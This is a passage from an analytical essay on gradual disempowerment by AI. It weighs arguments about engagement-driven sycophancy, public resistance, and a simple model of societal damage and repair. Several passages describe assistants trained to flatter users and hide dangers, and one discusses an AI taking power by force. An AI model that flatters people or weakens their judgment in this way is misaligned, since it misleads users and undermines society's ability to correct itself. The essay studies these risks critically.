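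Davidson doubts that the few people who run the leading states and AI companies would fail to coordinate when their own power was at stake. This is a fair objection to the claim that everyone would lose control, but it is less reassuring about engagement-driven misalignment. A small elite could keep its power while the public's judgment got worse, and might even benefit from the decline.

Consumers might also protect themselves. Davidson expects people to own the AI systems, and therefore to keep most of the wealth and continue deciding which culture sells. He also expects people exploited by AI to visibly do badly and lose status, while others copy those who flourish. Kulveit answers that culture largely determines what consumers want, so whoever produces most of it also influences demand. Duvenaud accepts that AI may always serve a market for culture people like, but expects that market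 to be a small niche beside a much larger machine economy.

Davidson's point about copying depends on people being able to see who is doing badly. They can easily see that someone spends all day on a phone, but it is much harder to see that a chatbot has made someone a little too sure of being right. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, even the flattered participants did not notice that the advice was worse. Copying successful people is therefore a better defence against compulsive use than against distorted judgment.

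Davidson also rejects the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that really served their interests could decide better and warn them of dangers. Duvenaud agrees that good advice from AI is the best reason for hope, but says it is unclear whether that advice will outweigh the competitive pressures. Governments may not let citizens have AI that would help them organise against the state, and leaders already ignore good advisers. Kulveit asks whose interests a government's AI would serve. If it served the institution, the human leaders might end up approving whatever the AI proposed.

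Engagement-driven misalignment could weaken correction more directly, because an assistant trained to please people is less likely to tell them they are making a mistake. Davidson develops this possibility while trying to make the strongest case for the other side. In this scenario, companies sell assistants that flatter their users in increasingly subtle ways, and customers prefer products that play down the danger. People who want truthful AI become a minority, and others hear their warnings as insults.

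Davidson found this story more convincing than expected but still thinks it unlikely. Users can check much of what an assistant tells them, which rewards honesty, and honesty may carry over to questions they cannot check. Employees of AI companies will also want truthful advice for themselves. The evidence on sycophancy supports only part of this argument. Newer models have almost stopped inventing references, which are easy to check, but they agree with users more readily, so honesty in one area does not seem to carry over reliably to the other.

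Davidson also argues that mild misalignment may not last, because companies could have millions of AI researchers work on removing it. The co-author replies that companies may know how to build safer AI but still not use it if it performs worse. OpenAI made this kind of choice in April 2025, when it went back to a version of GPT-4o that was milder but still sycophantic, though it replaced that version within months.

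### Whether rulers lose power quietly

Kulveit points to the British monarchy as a precedent. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. People could likewise remain the official owners of an economy they no longer direct.

A reader of Davidson's essay objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, others drove out James II, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to rulers who refused. If the comparison holds, it suggests AI would have to take power by force or the threat of it, which is much closer to the usual story of an AI takeover.

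The same reader thought persuasion had played some part. Kings and aristocrats read Voltaire, who argued against their privileges, because few writers on their own side were as witty. AI could end that scarcity. If groups defending human interests paid for only 1% of all AI-made content, that content might still be as entertaining as the rest, and people would probably prefer it. This is a good objection to the idea that whoever produces the most culture must win. However, it assumes that people see both kinds, and a recommender system or personal assistant may decide what they see.

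### Resistance and conflict

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the damage worse and ignore feedback that would slow it down. In Jedlička's view, both treat people as onlookers who slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Historically, disruptive technology has repeatedly led to organised resistance, such as that of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812.

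Jedlička lists resistance to AI that has already begun. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI, protesters have held hunger strikes, and others have tried to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data. The people whose jobs are at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt and regulate AI differently, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

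The repair model shows how much difference resistance could make. Suppose new damage starts at 12 points a year, but people resist more as things get worse, and each point of damage cuts the inflow by 1%:

12 × (1 − D/100) = 0.4 × D × (1 − D/100), so D = 30

Damage no longer runs away, and it settles at the same level as when repair never weakened. With resistance a third as strong, damage would still stop growing at 50, but a shock that pushed it past 60 would start it growing again. So the argument for permanent damage depends on resistance being weak, and neither scenario gives much evidence that it would be.

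Jedlička somewhat overstates how one-sided the scenarios are. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries, and she says that a society's capacity for self-correction weakens, which implies that it had some. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, but expect governments with AI-run security forces to need citizens less and suppress them more easily. Their argument again depends on AI replacing people, here the police officers and soldiers who might refuse an order.

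Resistance may not help either. Jedlička notes that authorities can crush a revolt and come out stronger, delaying change for decades, and that disputes over AI could turn violent. Societies have often escaped technological traps before, but Jedlička sees no guarantee that they would escape one involving AI that outthinks them. Engagement-ranked feeds could also make resistance less useful, because they help angry people find each other but rank hostile posts above plans that opponents might agree on.

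### Signs of stronger or weaker correction in 2026

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The ratings in the Claude study suggest that users' approval may fail to alert companies to a problem just when they need the warning. But journalists, researchers and the companies' own staff can still find the problem, as Anthropic's researchers did.

Duvenaud saw the protests that made OpenAI bring back GPT-4o in August 2025 as an early glimpse of people demanding resources for an AI they were attached to. He did not call this disempowerment, since the users got what they wanted. Their attachment delayed the model's retirement by about six months but did not prevent it.

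Children have gained legal protection from companion chatbots more quickly than they did from social media. But the people who acted were mostly adults whose own judgment the products had not obviously harmed, so this is weak evidence of how well a society can correct damage to the judgment of its voters and officials.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much popular culture AI produces, how common and how deep people's relationships with AI are, and what share of major business decisions AI makes. These figures would show how far AI had replaced people, but a society could rely heavily on AI and still correct its mistakes quickly. A more direct measure of correction would be how long comparable errors last, such as how long a false rumour about a vaccine circulates before most people stop believing it. If that time grew over the years, and grew most where people relied most on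 engagement-driven products, that would be serious evidence that the damage was weakening society's ability to correct its mistakes.

Even people who take the danger seriously are unsure what to do about it. In *Gradual disempowerment*, 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely these scenarios are and which remedies would help. Zvi Mowshowitz, who finds the argument convincing, wrote in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he knew of no good solution. Kulveit and colleagues agree that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process as a whole. Engagement is an easier part of the problem because companies can change what they reward. When Facebook stopped giving weight to angry reactions, people used it as much as before.
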